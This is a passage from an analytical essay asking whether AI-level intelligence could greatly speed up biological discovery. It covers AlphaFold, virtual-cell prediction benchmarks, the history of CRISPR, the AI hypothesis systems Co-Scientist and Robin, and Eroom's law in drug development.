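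If that held generally, 20,000 experiments on single genes would be enough to predict most of what 200 million pairs do. That is far from certain, because 124 pairs are a tiny sample and come from one kind of cancer cell. The finding also poses a problem for the argument from complexity. It makes biology look more manageable, but mostly because the effects add up, and adding them doesn't take superhuman intelligence.

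Drug developers also have only a fraction of all genes to choose from. In *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, Chang estimates that conventional drugs could act on the proteins of perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 genes, of which around 700 already have an approved drug. A laboratory could test a few thousand genes one at a time in a dish, but finding out what each one does in a patient is much harder.

### When two explanations fit all the data

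Sometimes no amount of analysis will do. Suppose the hypothetical developers of the inflammation drug survey a great many people and find that the level of their signalling protein, P, and the amount of inflammation, I, have a correlation of 0.6. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the protein might be causing the inflammation:

I = 0.6P + noise

Or the inflammation might be causing the protein:

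P = 0.6I + noise

If P and I both follow a bell curve, these two models predict the same pattern of data, however many people the survey covers. But they predict different results for a drug that holds the protein one standard deviation lower. Inflammation falls by 0.6 in the model where the protein is the cause, and doesn't change in the model where the protein is only a by-product.

Several models of a protein's role can fit the same survey data equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. A genius can't tell from the survey which model is right any better than a student can, but an experiment that blocks the protein will show which one is. With thousands of variables, vastly more rival models fit everything anyone has measured. High dimensionality was supposed to make intelligence more valuable, but it also makes it easier to come up with a brilliant theory that fits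 the data and is still wrong.

A clever researcher can choose the experiment that best separates rival explanations, or find a natural experiment that already does. For example, some people are born with a variant that disables the gene PCSK9. Chang cites a 15-year follow-up in which they had an 88 per cent lower rate of coronary heart disease. People inherit such variants more or less at random, so this is much better evidence of cause and effect than an ordinary correlation, and several companies have developed drugs based on it.

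Chang argues that nobody will find another gene like PCSK9 by reasoning harder about what is already known. To find GPR75, a gene linked to body weight, the drug company Regeneron sequenced the genes of about 640,000 people. About 250 of them carried a protective variant, and carriers had 54 per cent lower odds of obesity. Five years later, no GPR75 drug had reached a human trial.

No one could have made the GPR75 discovery without the sequences, however much they thought. But the sequences now exist, and a better analyst might well find more in them. Returns to intelligence probably jump each time someone finishes a large new dataset, then fall again as analysts find most of what is in it.

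### AlphaFold

Protein structure prediction is the best evidence that better thinking can solve a high-dimensional problem in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, far more than the trillion gene triples. Yet in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most single proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them.

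The number of possible shapes turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it is to predict a protein's structure. Most proteins settle into one main shape, so there is a definite answer. Each amino acid touches only a few others, which makes the structure sparse. Positions that touch also tend to change together as proteins evolve, so comparing sequences across related species gives clues to the shape.

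The data were also unusually good. Over about 50 years, laboratories had deposited some 170,000 measured structures in a free public database. Since 1994, a contest called CASP had given the field a rigorous test every two years, in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

AlphaFold's improvement is close to a measurement of returns to intelligence with other inputs fixed, because every research group could download the same protein structures. In the hardest category at CASP, its median score rose from roughly 60 out of 100 in 2018 to 87 in 2020, while the public data grew only modestly. Most of that gain must have come from better methods and more computing. But the same methods would have had no data to train on without the 50 years of laboratory work that produced the structures.

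By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold 3 (2024) extended the predictions to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. Researchers now design new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Other systems start from DNA, such as AlphaGenome, which predicts how active a stretch of DNA will be. But Jones's doubt about AlphaFold's effect on drug design is still reasonable, because researchers can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will help anyone.

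### Predicting how cells respond

A harder problem, and one closer to medicine, is predicting how a cell will respond to a change, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. Researchers call a model that can do this a virtual cell. A good one would let them try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the most promising in a wet lab.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested seven AI models on this problem. Five were foundation models, which developers train on a large body of general data (here, gene activity in millions of cells) and then adapt to particular tasks. The researchers showed the models what happened when 100 genes were turned up singly and 62 pairs were turned up together, then asked them to predict 62 further pairs. For comparison they used a sum:

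predicted activity with A and B changed = (activity with A changed) + (activity with B changed) − (activity with neither changed)

All seven models made substantially larger errors than the sum. By definition, the sum can't predict interactions, so a model that handles many variables at once should have excelled at predicting them. None of the models detected interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

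The researchers also asked for the effects of single genes that the models had not seen changed before. Here the comparison was with a simple linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

The baseline model predicts the activity of every measured gene after each genetic change. It uses ten numbers to describe each measured gene and ten to describe each changed gene, links the two sets, and adds each measured gene's average activity across all the changes. No AI model consistently beat this baseline, or even the average alone.

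The same linear model consistently beat every other approach when P came from experiments that changed genes in a different type of cell. Training on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than starting from random numbers. Non-identifiability would lead us to expect this, because observing undisturbed cells reveals which genes are active together, but not what changing one would do.

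The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other groups reached similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a Pfizer study, found that a simple method outperformed the leading deep-learning models. In *Systema*, three well-known models performed about as well as plain averages across ten datasets.

Defenders of the AI models blame the scoring, according to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026). They have a point. Measurements of gene activity are very noisy, and a model that always predicts the average never makes a large mistake, while one that tries to predict real differences is penalized for every miss. The results also depend on what predictions are scored against. When *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) scored them against individual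 cells instead of averages over many cells, the simple sum did worse than a trivial guess, and a newer AI model did much better.

Some newer models also perform best on standard measures. The model in *PerturbDiff* (2026) outperformed the others on nearly all of 12 measures in two large datasets, though it came second in a smaller one. But *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports the opposite on four other datasets. A review of the field, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question remains open.

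### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A blind contest can help with a dispute about scoring, and Arc Institute modeled one on CASP. In the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, teams saw the effects of turning down some genes in human embryonic stem cells, then had to predict the effects of turning down others in the same cells. Over 1,200 teams submitted predictions. Arc Institute concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive methods on all three measures, and almost all of them did worse than a simple average on one measure.

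The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined deep learning with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in earlier experiments. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes how the company ranked highly with regression, a much older technique. Teams also found they could raise one of the scores just by exaggerating their predictions. So in its first year the contest rewarded a good deal of ingenuity unrelated to biology.

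Arc made the 2026 contest harder by requiring teams to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in cell types they had never seen altered. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that this is closer to what biologists need, because many important cells, such as rare types and diseased cells that won't grow in a dish, are difficult or impossible to experiment on. Models also tend to fail at this kind of prediction. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) found that good results on familiar data did not carry over to new data.

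The results came out in November 2026. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.44. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.33, and the next five teams were within 0.02 of FlowState. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the contest, the leading teams all looked up the effect of turning down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted it for the new ones. Public experiments in one type of cancer cell had already covered 277 of the 300 genes.

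Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. The company sells the machines that produce such data, so it has a reason to say this, but the size of its lead makes the claim believable. FlowState's result is stronger evidence that intelligence helps. The two-person team had no laboratory or private data, and spent much of its effort making 222 public datasets from 128 studies comparable with one another. Among the 805 teams that finished, this careful thought about existing data put FlowState ahead of Xaira, a company with a foundation model trained on 37 million cells, but well behind Illumina.

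Arc's analysis, as DeepTech深科技 reports it, also shows that the top ten models in the practice round underestimated how differently cell types respond when the same gene is turned down. The models predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 across cell types, but the real similarity was 0.55. They captured what cells have in common, but little of what makes each type different. Medicine often depends on those differences, since a cancer drug has to harm tumour cells more than healthy ones.

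The models also predicted far too many effects. In the practice round, turning down a gene typically caused significant changes in 22 to 44 others, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. In the final, the models did noticeably worse on a type of brain cancer cell in which each intervention affected a median of 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two cell types. This fits the idea that effects are harder to predict when they involve more genes, although one cell type isn't enough to prove it.

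### The best results so far

A few days later, on 1 December, a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania published a stronger result. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on 564 million cells and 15,905 interventions, including drugs and genetic changes. Across 32 tests, the model recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal, compared with 33 per cent for predicting the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

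"Achievable" here means relative to an estimate of how much a perfect prediction could get right. Wang and colleagues scored their model against this estimate because repeated experiments on cells often agree only modestly, and no model should have to predict noise. Such estimates are hard to get right. *OCCAM* (2026), which presents another new model, plots how well experiments reproduce each other but notes that this is not a ceiling, presumably because a model that has learned from many experiments can average out noise that a single repeat can't.

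CellGemma is good evidence that the poor results of 2025 did not mark a permanent limit. Its design may explain some of the improvement, since it predicts only how a response differs from the average and so doesn't have to relearn what all cells do. But it also had far more data than most earlier models, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Half of the achievable signal is still missing, and predicting how cells in a dish respond is not yet the same as predicting how a patient will. Scannell's view that computation in biology is often limited by data more than by algorithms fits most of this record, though AlphaFold shows that a better algorithm can matter enormously once the data are there.

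All of these models, including AlphaFold, only predict the results of experiments that people have chosen. Amodei's virtual biologist would choose the experiments itself, and the arithmetic of pooled tests shows that choosing well can make thousands of experiments unnecessary. It might make quick progress on problems where today's models fail, by collecting the missing data.

Wang and colleagues tried a small version of this. Some thyroid tumours carry too little of a protein called GPNMB for engineered immune cells to recognise and kill them. The team used CellGemma to simulate turning down each gene and adding each of 15,000 compounds, then tested promising candidates in the laboratory. Some compounds raised GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the tumour cells, though how well they worked varied between cell lines. The researchers chose the disease, the protein and the question themselves,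 and used CellGemma to decide which candidates to test first.

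## Whether past breakthroughs were waiting for cleverer scientists

Amodei bases his case for the virtual biologist more on the history of discovery than on prediction models like CellGemma. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, optogenetics (making nerve cells fire with light), mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, which lets researchers edit a chosen gene in a living cell. His tenfold estimate applies to these discoveries. He thinks a shortage of talent holds them back, and he expects most other progress in medicine to follow from them.

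His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that successful projects were often small, that most discoveries don't depend on one another, and that many could have come years earlier.

### Talent, small projects and independence

Repeated major discoveries by the same scientist suggest skill, because luck alone would produce very few of them. If 1,000 equally good laboratories shared 40 major discoveries at random, we would expect only 0.78 pairs of discoveries to come from the same laboratory. So if repeats are common, laboratories must differ. They could differ in talent, but also in money, equipment and students, all of which increase after an early success. Feng Zhang helped develop optogenetics as a doctoral student and later used CRISPR to edit genes in human cells. He is evidently very good, but he also did this work at Stanford, Harvard and MIT.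 AI would add talent to a laboratory, but not money, equipment or students.

The discovery of CRISPR only partly fits the pattern of the same scientists making several breakthroughs. Eric Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016) notes that many of its pioneers did their key work near the start of their careers, some before the age of 30, and often far from the leading research centres. Neither earlier breakthroughs nor generous funding explains their success, so luck may have played a larger part.

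Amodei has in mind small projects that succeeded. Suppose 10,000 small projects produce ten major discoveries and ten large projects produce one. Nearly all the discoveries then come from small projects, even though a large project is 100 times as likely to succeed. Small projects also depend on large ones. Anyone can search a public DNA database for almost nothing, but only because governments and laboratories paid to fill it.

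That kind of reliance also weakens the claim that discoveries are independent. Sequencing came before CRISPR, and designers of mRNA vaccines start from a virus's genetic sequence. Amodei accepts that some discoveries have to wait for others, though he thinks most don't. In a footnote he quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". Brenner's ranking supports Amodei's emphasis on tools, but Brenner also put ideas last.

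The claim that discoveries could have come earlier matters most because it comes closest to directly measuring what better thinking would have gained. Amodei gives CRISPR as an example.

### CRISPR from 1987 to 2012

Many bacteria store short pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them. These pieces, called spacers, sit between copies of a repeated sequence. The cell copies a spacer into RNA, which guides a cutting protein to any matching DNA. In the version that researchers adapted for gene editing, the protein is Cas9. Researchers can make Cas9 cut almost any gene by supplying a different guide RNA, and the cell's attempt to repair the cut changes the gene.

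Amodei writes that scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for gene editing. Lander's history doesn't support this timeline. Researchers saw the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody linked them to immunity until 2003, and two researchers proposed using the system for editing in 2008.

Lander's account is contested. He led the Broad Institute, which co-owned disputed CRISPR patents, and Tracy Vence's *"Heroes of CRISPR" Disputed* reports that his article did not disclose this. But the order of events matters more here than who deserves the credit, and that order can be checked against published papers.

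| Year | Step | What it mainly waited for |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese group reports odd repeats in the bacterium *E. coli* | DNA sequencing; the find was incidental |
| 1993–2002 | Francisco Mojica and others find similar repeats in about 40 microbes | More sequences, and someone who cared |
| 2003 | Mojica matches spacers to viruses and infers an immune system | Larger DNA databases |
| 2005 | Three groups publish the link to viruses | Journals |
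| 2007 | A team shows bacteria gaining immunity by adding spacers | Experiments |
| 2008 | Researchers reprogram the guides, show that the target is DNA and propose gene editing | Experiments, then an idea |
| 2010 | A team shows that Cas9 cuts DNA at a precise position | A lucky strain in which cutting was inefficient |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel report tracrRNA, a second RNA that Cas9 needs | Faster RNA sequencing |
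| 2012 | Two groups program Cas9 to cut chosen DNA in a test tube | A full list of parts, then experiments |

Mojica, at the University of Alicante, had almost no money or laboratory space, so he worked with computers. He had already searched for matches to his spacers and found nothing. In August 2003 he tried again, pasting them one by one into a search program. Even then, only 88 of about 4,500 spacers resembled any known sequence, but two thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA. A cleverer person searching the smaller databases of the mid-1990s would probably have found nothing either.

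On the other hand, AI does this kind of work well. A program could have repeated Mojica's search every month and caught the first match soon after it entered the database. Lander points out that open-ended analysis of large datasets revealed the repeats, their function and tracrRNA. More thinking could help here even if it were no cleverer, because some of it could go to a question that hardly anyone cared about.

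Several groups also reached the same results at nearly the same time. While Mojica was looking for a journal, a laboratory run by the French defence ministry found the link to viruses in 61 samples of plague bacteria from Vietnam, and a third group found it too. Virginijus Siksnys in Vilnius and the team of Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna submitted their papers on programmable DNA cutting two months apart. When rivals are that close, another brilliant scientist working on the same step brings it forward by only a few months.

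The idea of gene editing also came quickly. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer proposed it a year after the 2007 immunity experiments and applied for a patent, which they later abandoned for lack of experimental evidence. According to ASBMB's *From bacterial immunity to scientific revolution*, Krzysztof Chylinski, who worked in Charpentier's laboratory, recalled that possible applications had occurred to many researchers. For the next four years, people had the idea but didn't know all the parts of the system.

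Better thinking could have shortened those years. Charpentier had searched a bacterial genome by computer for unknown RNAs, and one of the candidate regions was next to the CRISPR repeats. She couldn't follow this up until she and Vogel sequenced the cell's RNA and found that tracrRNA was the third most abundant kind. But tracrRNA contains a stretch of 25 letters that pairs almost perfectly with the repeats, so a sharper analyst might have spotted it from the genome alone. Better judgement at journals would also have helped. Four rejected Mojica's paper, and it took 18 months to appear.

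At a generous guess, better thinking could have saved five of the 25 years between 1987 and 2012, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Recognizing the importance of the repeats in 1987 would have saved little time, because the databases still had to grow. Counting only from 2003, when the data were good enough, saving five of the nine years would be a speed-up of 2.25 times. A tenfold speed-up of the whole history would have required saving 22.5 years.

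Some of the work after 2012 also looks hard to skip. Zhang had begun adapting CRISPR to human cells in 2011 and got only a modest effect at first. He found that his version of Cas9 clumped in one part of the cell's nucleus, so he switched to Cas9 from another bacterium. The shortened guide RNA that Charpentier and Doudna had designed worked in a test tube but poorly in human cells, until Zhang and others restored part of it. A better scientist might have needed fewer attempts, but nobody had the data to predict all of these problems.

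### How many discoveries are waiting

Amodei could reply that the time one discovery takes matters less than the number of discoveries people can make at once. He suspects that hundreds of major discoveries are already within reach of scientists who are smarter and better at making connections.

Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, gives a rough estimate of how many discoveries are possible but not yet made. If one customer a minute enters a shop and each stays for ten minutes on average, the shop holds about ten customers. If one major discovery becomes possible each year and people make each one D years later on average, about D discoveries are possible but not yet made at any time.

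If scientists normally make one discovery a year and the average delay is five years, unlimited intelligence would make the five waiting discoveries at once, then one a year as new data and tools allowed. The total over ten years would be 15 discoveries instead of ten. If every discovery had waited 25 years, as Amodei says CRISPR did, the total would be 35. His forecast requires about 100 in ten years, which implies an average delay of 90 years.

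He has two good answers to this. First, Little's law assumes that discoveries become possible about as fast as people make them, and if most go unnoticed indefinitely, the backlog could be in the hundreds. Second, AI would also help build the tools that make further discoveries possible, so more than one a year might become possible. The first answer is hard to test because we can't count discoveries that nobody has made. The second makes the forecast depend on how fast AI can develop new tools, and therefore on laboratory work.

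### When funders look the other way

Some discoveries are delayed because funders don't believe in them. Amodei's example is mRNA vaccines, which give cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus that the immune system learns to recognise. For years the main problem was that injected mRNA caused inflammation. Katalin Karikó worked on mRNA at the University of Pennsylvania but struggled to win grants, and in 1995 the university demoted her. Ten years later, she and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of mRNA's building blocks prevented much of the inflammation. They won a Nobel Prize for this in 2023.

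Karikó already had the idea, so a cleverer scientist in her place might have had just as much trouble getting funding, but a cleverer funder would have helped. If AI could judge neglected proposals better than committees do, that would be a return to intelligence, though with a fixed budget other proposals would lose funding. AI might also share the committees' biases, because it learned from the same literature.

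Bare mRNA breaks down quickly and rarely gets into cells, so even with generous funding, the vaccines would have had to wait for other researchers to develop tiny fatty particles to carry it, which took decades. Neglect certainly delayed the vaccines by years, but probably by less than the full gap between Karikó's early work and 2020.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, found more direct evidence that discoveries can lie unused. In 1986 he argued that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later tool for finding such links, sets out his reasoning:

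1. Some papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. Other papers, which never mentioned Raynaud's, reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
3. Fish oil might therefore relieve Raynaud's.

Swanson called this kind of connection "undiscovered public knowledge". Each half is in print, but the people who read one half don't read the other. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes how he later connected magnesium with migraine in the same way. He didn't need new data for either connection, only to read more widely than specialists usually do. Language models can read far more widely than any person.

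But connections of this form are extremely common, and most lead nowhere. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* took everything with an indirect link to Raynaud's and ranked it by the number of intermediate concepts. Fish oil came 1,025th, so a laboratory working down the list would have tested 1,024 other ideas first. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine, and both ranked lower still under a more elaborate statistic.

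Better thinking could help a great deal here. Counting shared concepts takes no understanding of biology, but a reader who can judge whether each step makes sense might move fish oil from 1,025th place into the top ten and save a thousand experiments. A higher ranking still wouldn't show that fish oil helps patients, because thinning their blood might not warm their fingers.

Missing connections of this kind has probably delayed real treatments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite the cancer drug dabrafenib. Scientists understood how it worked by 2010. Its ability to protect hearing follows from that mechanism, but they took another ten years to discover it, and did so by screening many drugs. For three other drugs, the gaps between the key insight and the new use were 5, 13 and 22 years. These examples are all successes, however, and nobody has listed the equally logical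 connections that turned out to be wrong.

### Hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin

Machines were making discoveries in biology before language models existed. *Automating the practice of science* describes two robot scientists, Adam and Eve. Adam worked out what certain yeast genes do, and Eve found that triclosan, an ingredient in toothpaste, might work against malaria. Both ran their own experiments but worked on narrow problems. The newer systems can take on almost any disease, but people do the laboratory work.

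*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system made up of several AI agents. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, and a third compares them in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. Other agents rewrite and combine the best hypotheses, and the cycle repeats.

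Robin comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Given the name of a disease, it reads the literature, proposes ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and picks a laboratory test for one of them. It then suggests and ranks 30 drugs. People run the test and upload the results, which Robin analyses before proposing another round. *Nature* published the papers on both systems in May 2026.

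| System | Proposal | How new it was | Tested in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Five approved drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer | Some had earlier evidence behind them | Cancer cells | Three slowed the cells |
| Co-Scientist | Three more drugs for the same cancer | Nobody had tried them against it, as far as the system could find | Cancer cells | One worked clearly |
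| Co-Scientist | Three targets for liver scarring | New for this disease | Miniature livers grown from human cells | Drugs against two of them reduced scarring |
| Co-Scientist | How certain DNA elements spread between bacteria | Matched an unpublished finding | Bacteria, in the researchers' own earlier work | Correct |
| Robin | A class of drugs called ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration, which causes blindness | Others had proposed them for the wet form | Retinal cells | Two improved how the cells clear waste |

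Four of the eight single drugs for leukaemia slowed the cancer cells. This result is hard to judge without knowing how many drugs would have done the same if oncologists had chosen them unaided. Experts also helped choose the drugs, picking the first five from Co-Scientist's top 30.

The most original of the four, KIRA6, worked well in only one type of leukaemia cell. It halved that cell's growth at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for the non-leukaemia comparison cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to work on them would also harm the comparison cells.

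Binimetinib, already approved for melanoma, looked even better, and was effective at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four types. But drugs that work well in a dish can disappoint in people, and binimetinib had already done little on its own in a phase II trial in leukaemia patients. Those patients had relapsed after other treatments, and Co-Scientist suggested that the drug might work better in new patients.

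The bacterial result drew the most attention, because Co-Scientist took two days to reach a conclusion that had taken José Penadés and his colleagues years. They wanted to know how certain DNA elements that carry genes for antibiotic resistance get into so many bacterial species. Co-Scientist's top hypothesis was that the elements use tails from many different viruses, which the team had already confirmed but not published. *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, from Imperial College London, quotes Penadés explaining that his group deliberately chose a question it had already explored.

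That made it a good test of reasoning but a poor measure of the time saved. The team's years of work had included experiments, and the researchers gave Co-Scientist a question they already knew had an answer. They also gave it their 2023 paper, which reported that the elements take tails from viruses infecting the same cell. Penadés has said that everything needed was already in print, "but in different bits". The answer was therefore undiscovered public knowledge in Swanson's sense, and the people who knew the subject best had missed it. They had assumed that the elements could only use tails from inside the same cell, and Co-Scientist may have done well because it didn't rely on that assumption.

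Robin's discovery was similar. The system suggested helping retinal cells clear waste, and one of the first drugs it proposed, Y-27632, did so. Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had chosen it and found a single earlier paper reporting that effect in retinal cells. In the next round, Robin suggested a related drug, ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased waste clearance 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the experiment found only a 1.75-fold increase.

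Judging ideas is hard for people as well. Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 research problems, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5. Its lead over human experts' own best guesses was larger, but that comparison used Co-Scientist's own Elo ratings.

Both papers also understate what AI can do now. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0 and Robin on o4-mini and Claude 3.7, all far weaker than the models of late 2026. Newer models will probably find more connections and rank them better. But Gottweis and colleagues warn that their system has access to only open-access papers and few negative results, and a smarter model can't learn from unpublished failed experiments.

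Except for the bacterial mechanism, these successes are new uses for existing drugs or new targets for them. These can matter a great deal to patients, especially as doctors already know how safe an approved drug is. But Amodei's tenfold claim is about discoveries on the scale of CRISPR, and none of these proposals is a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The leukaemia drugs and Robin's eye treatment also still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia.

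## What drug development since 1950 shows

The ideas that Co-Scientist and Robin produced will help patients only if companies can turn them into medicines. Developing a new medicine became steadily more expensive from 1950 to 2010, even though researchers' tools improved enormously. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues called this trend Eroom's law. The name reverses the spelling of "Moore", because Moore's law describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

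The number of new drugs the FDA approved per dollar that drug and biotechnology companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Over sixty years, approvals per dollar fell roughly a hundredfold. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of approvals did not fall. It stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug kept growing.

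Over the same period, DNA sequencing, computer-aided drug design and high-throughput screening (machines that test huge numbers of compounds) appeared or became orders of magnitude cheaper. Yet even with these tools and faster computers, finding a drug costs 100 times as much as it did in 1950, according to Scannell, quoted in Century of Bio.

The data are rough. An approval in the 1960s required much less evidence than one today. The spending figures came from PhRMA, an American trade group, and leave out many small companies. Johnson & Johnson (2025) cites an estimate that the whole industry spent $276 billion on research in 2021, 2.7 times PhRMA's figure of $102 billion. But even an error that large equals only about 13 years of decline under Eroom's law. If small companies' share of spending has grown since 1950, the true decline was steeper than the published figures show.

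### Four causes

In the 2012 paper, Scannell and his coauthors proposed four causes. Scannell told Lubroth in 2026 that the causes are still broadly right for the years up to 2010, though he would now describe some of them differently.

Scannell calls one of them the "better than the Beatles" problem. If old songs cost almost nothing and nobody ever tired of them, a new band would have to be better than the Beatles to sell anything. Drug companies are in that position, because a drug works just as well after its patent expires and generic copies often cost about a tenth as much. He reports that generics made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90 per cent now. Companies therefore have little reason to develop another antidepressant, and turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* notes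 that approvals fell from 37.2 a year in the late 1990s to 22.6 a year in 2005–2009, and tentatively blames government rules that favour cheap generics over longer protection for new drugs.

Regulators also became more cautious. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States began requiring proof that new drugs work. Each later scandal brought more requirements, and regulators rarely loosened them. Scannell would now rename this cause, because he thinks regulators mostly reflect what the public expects. Doctors in the 1950s tried drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people today, and may have learned faster as a result.

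Another cause was drug companies' habit of responding to every problem by adding money and staff. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, and returns stayed high until around 2000, so companies had little need to economise. Research spending now exceeds profits, and Scannell thinks the habit has weakened.

Finally, researchers overrated what molecular biology and mass screening could do. By the 1990s, companies typically started with a single protein and screened for the molecules that bound to it most tightly. Many of those molecules were bad drugs in other ways, and chemists couldn't fix them later. James Black had worked differently. After beta blockers, he moved on to drugs that reduce stomach acid, and Scannell recalls that Black's team tested some of these in live animals in the early 1970s. Each round of testing was slow and covered very few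 compounds, but the same test showed how a drug affected stomach acid, what side effects it had and how the body handled it.

More intelligence would help with only some of these causes. A more intelligent scientist might have realised sooner that a molecule that binds tightly to its target can still be a poor drug, but no amount of intelligence would make old drugs less effective or patients more willing to accept risk.

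Success also made the industry's best methods less useful. Tests in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted drugs' effects in people well, so companies found good drugs for those conditions and then had little reason to look for more. Scannell argues that this left companies with diseases whose preclinical models have low predictive validity, meaning that they are poor predictors of results in patients.

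### The trend since 2010

The decline in drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010. Scannell says the figure has since "bumped around flat", so it has not recovered.

Official figures support him. The table shows the FDA's yearly counts of new drugs divided by American drug manufacturers' research spending in 2017 dollars. The counts come from the FDA's *Novel Drugs Summary 2016* and *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), and the spending figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*.

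| Years | New drugs per year | Research spending per year | New drugs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2015 | about 30 | $65 billion | 0.46 |
| 2016–2019 | 44 | $83 billion | 0.53 |
| 2020–2024 | 49 | $115 billion | 0.43 |

The figure for 2016 to 2024 as a whole is 0.46, the same as in the previous nine years. Under Eroom's law, it would have halved to 0.23.

These figures leave out research spending abroad, so the trend is more reliable than the level. The drop after 2020 may partly reflect a delay, because companies have sharply increased their spending since 2018 and a drug takes many years to reach approval. PhRMA's numbers show the same trend, but only weakly once adjusted for inflation. Endpoints News' *Pharma R&D spending in the US more than doubles in a decade* reports that members' worldwide spending doubled between 2013 and 2021 without a matching rise in approvals. After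 inflation, spending rose only about 70 per cent, and approvals rose nearly as much, from a typical 30 a year to 50 in 2021.

Other measures look worse. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost of bringing a drug to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010. The 2025 figure is $2.67 billion, about 50% higher after inflation. Had Eroom's law held, the cost would have tripled. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, also finds that efficiency has stabilised. But it finds no lasting turnaround, because too many drugs still fail late in testing.

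Part of the improvement since 2010 comes from drugs for rare diseases. Many of these diseases have a simple genetic cause, and cheap sequencing made it easier to find the cause, build a good preclinical model and identify the patients. Half of the 46 new drugs the FDA approved in 2025 were for rare diseases. Better tools have raised productivity where the biology is simple, but the average new drug now has fewer potential patients, so the number of patients helped per dollar may still be falling.

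This year looks better. The FDA had approved 46 novel drugs by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). At that pace the year would end with about 60, just above the previous ten-year high of 59 in 2018. Meanwhile, the 16 largest drug companies cut their R&D spending from $165 billion to $159 billion in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape*. AI can't have contributed much to the approvals, because clinical development takes a median of ten years and most of these drugs entered human trials long before today's models existed.

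The IQVIA Institute forecasts 70 to 80 launches of new substances a year worldwide over the next five years, compared with an average of 78 over the last five. It bases the forecast on past success rates, so the number would be too low if AI raised those rates.

### Falling productivity in other fields

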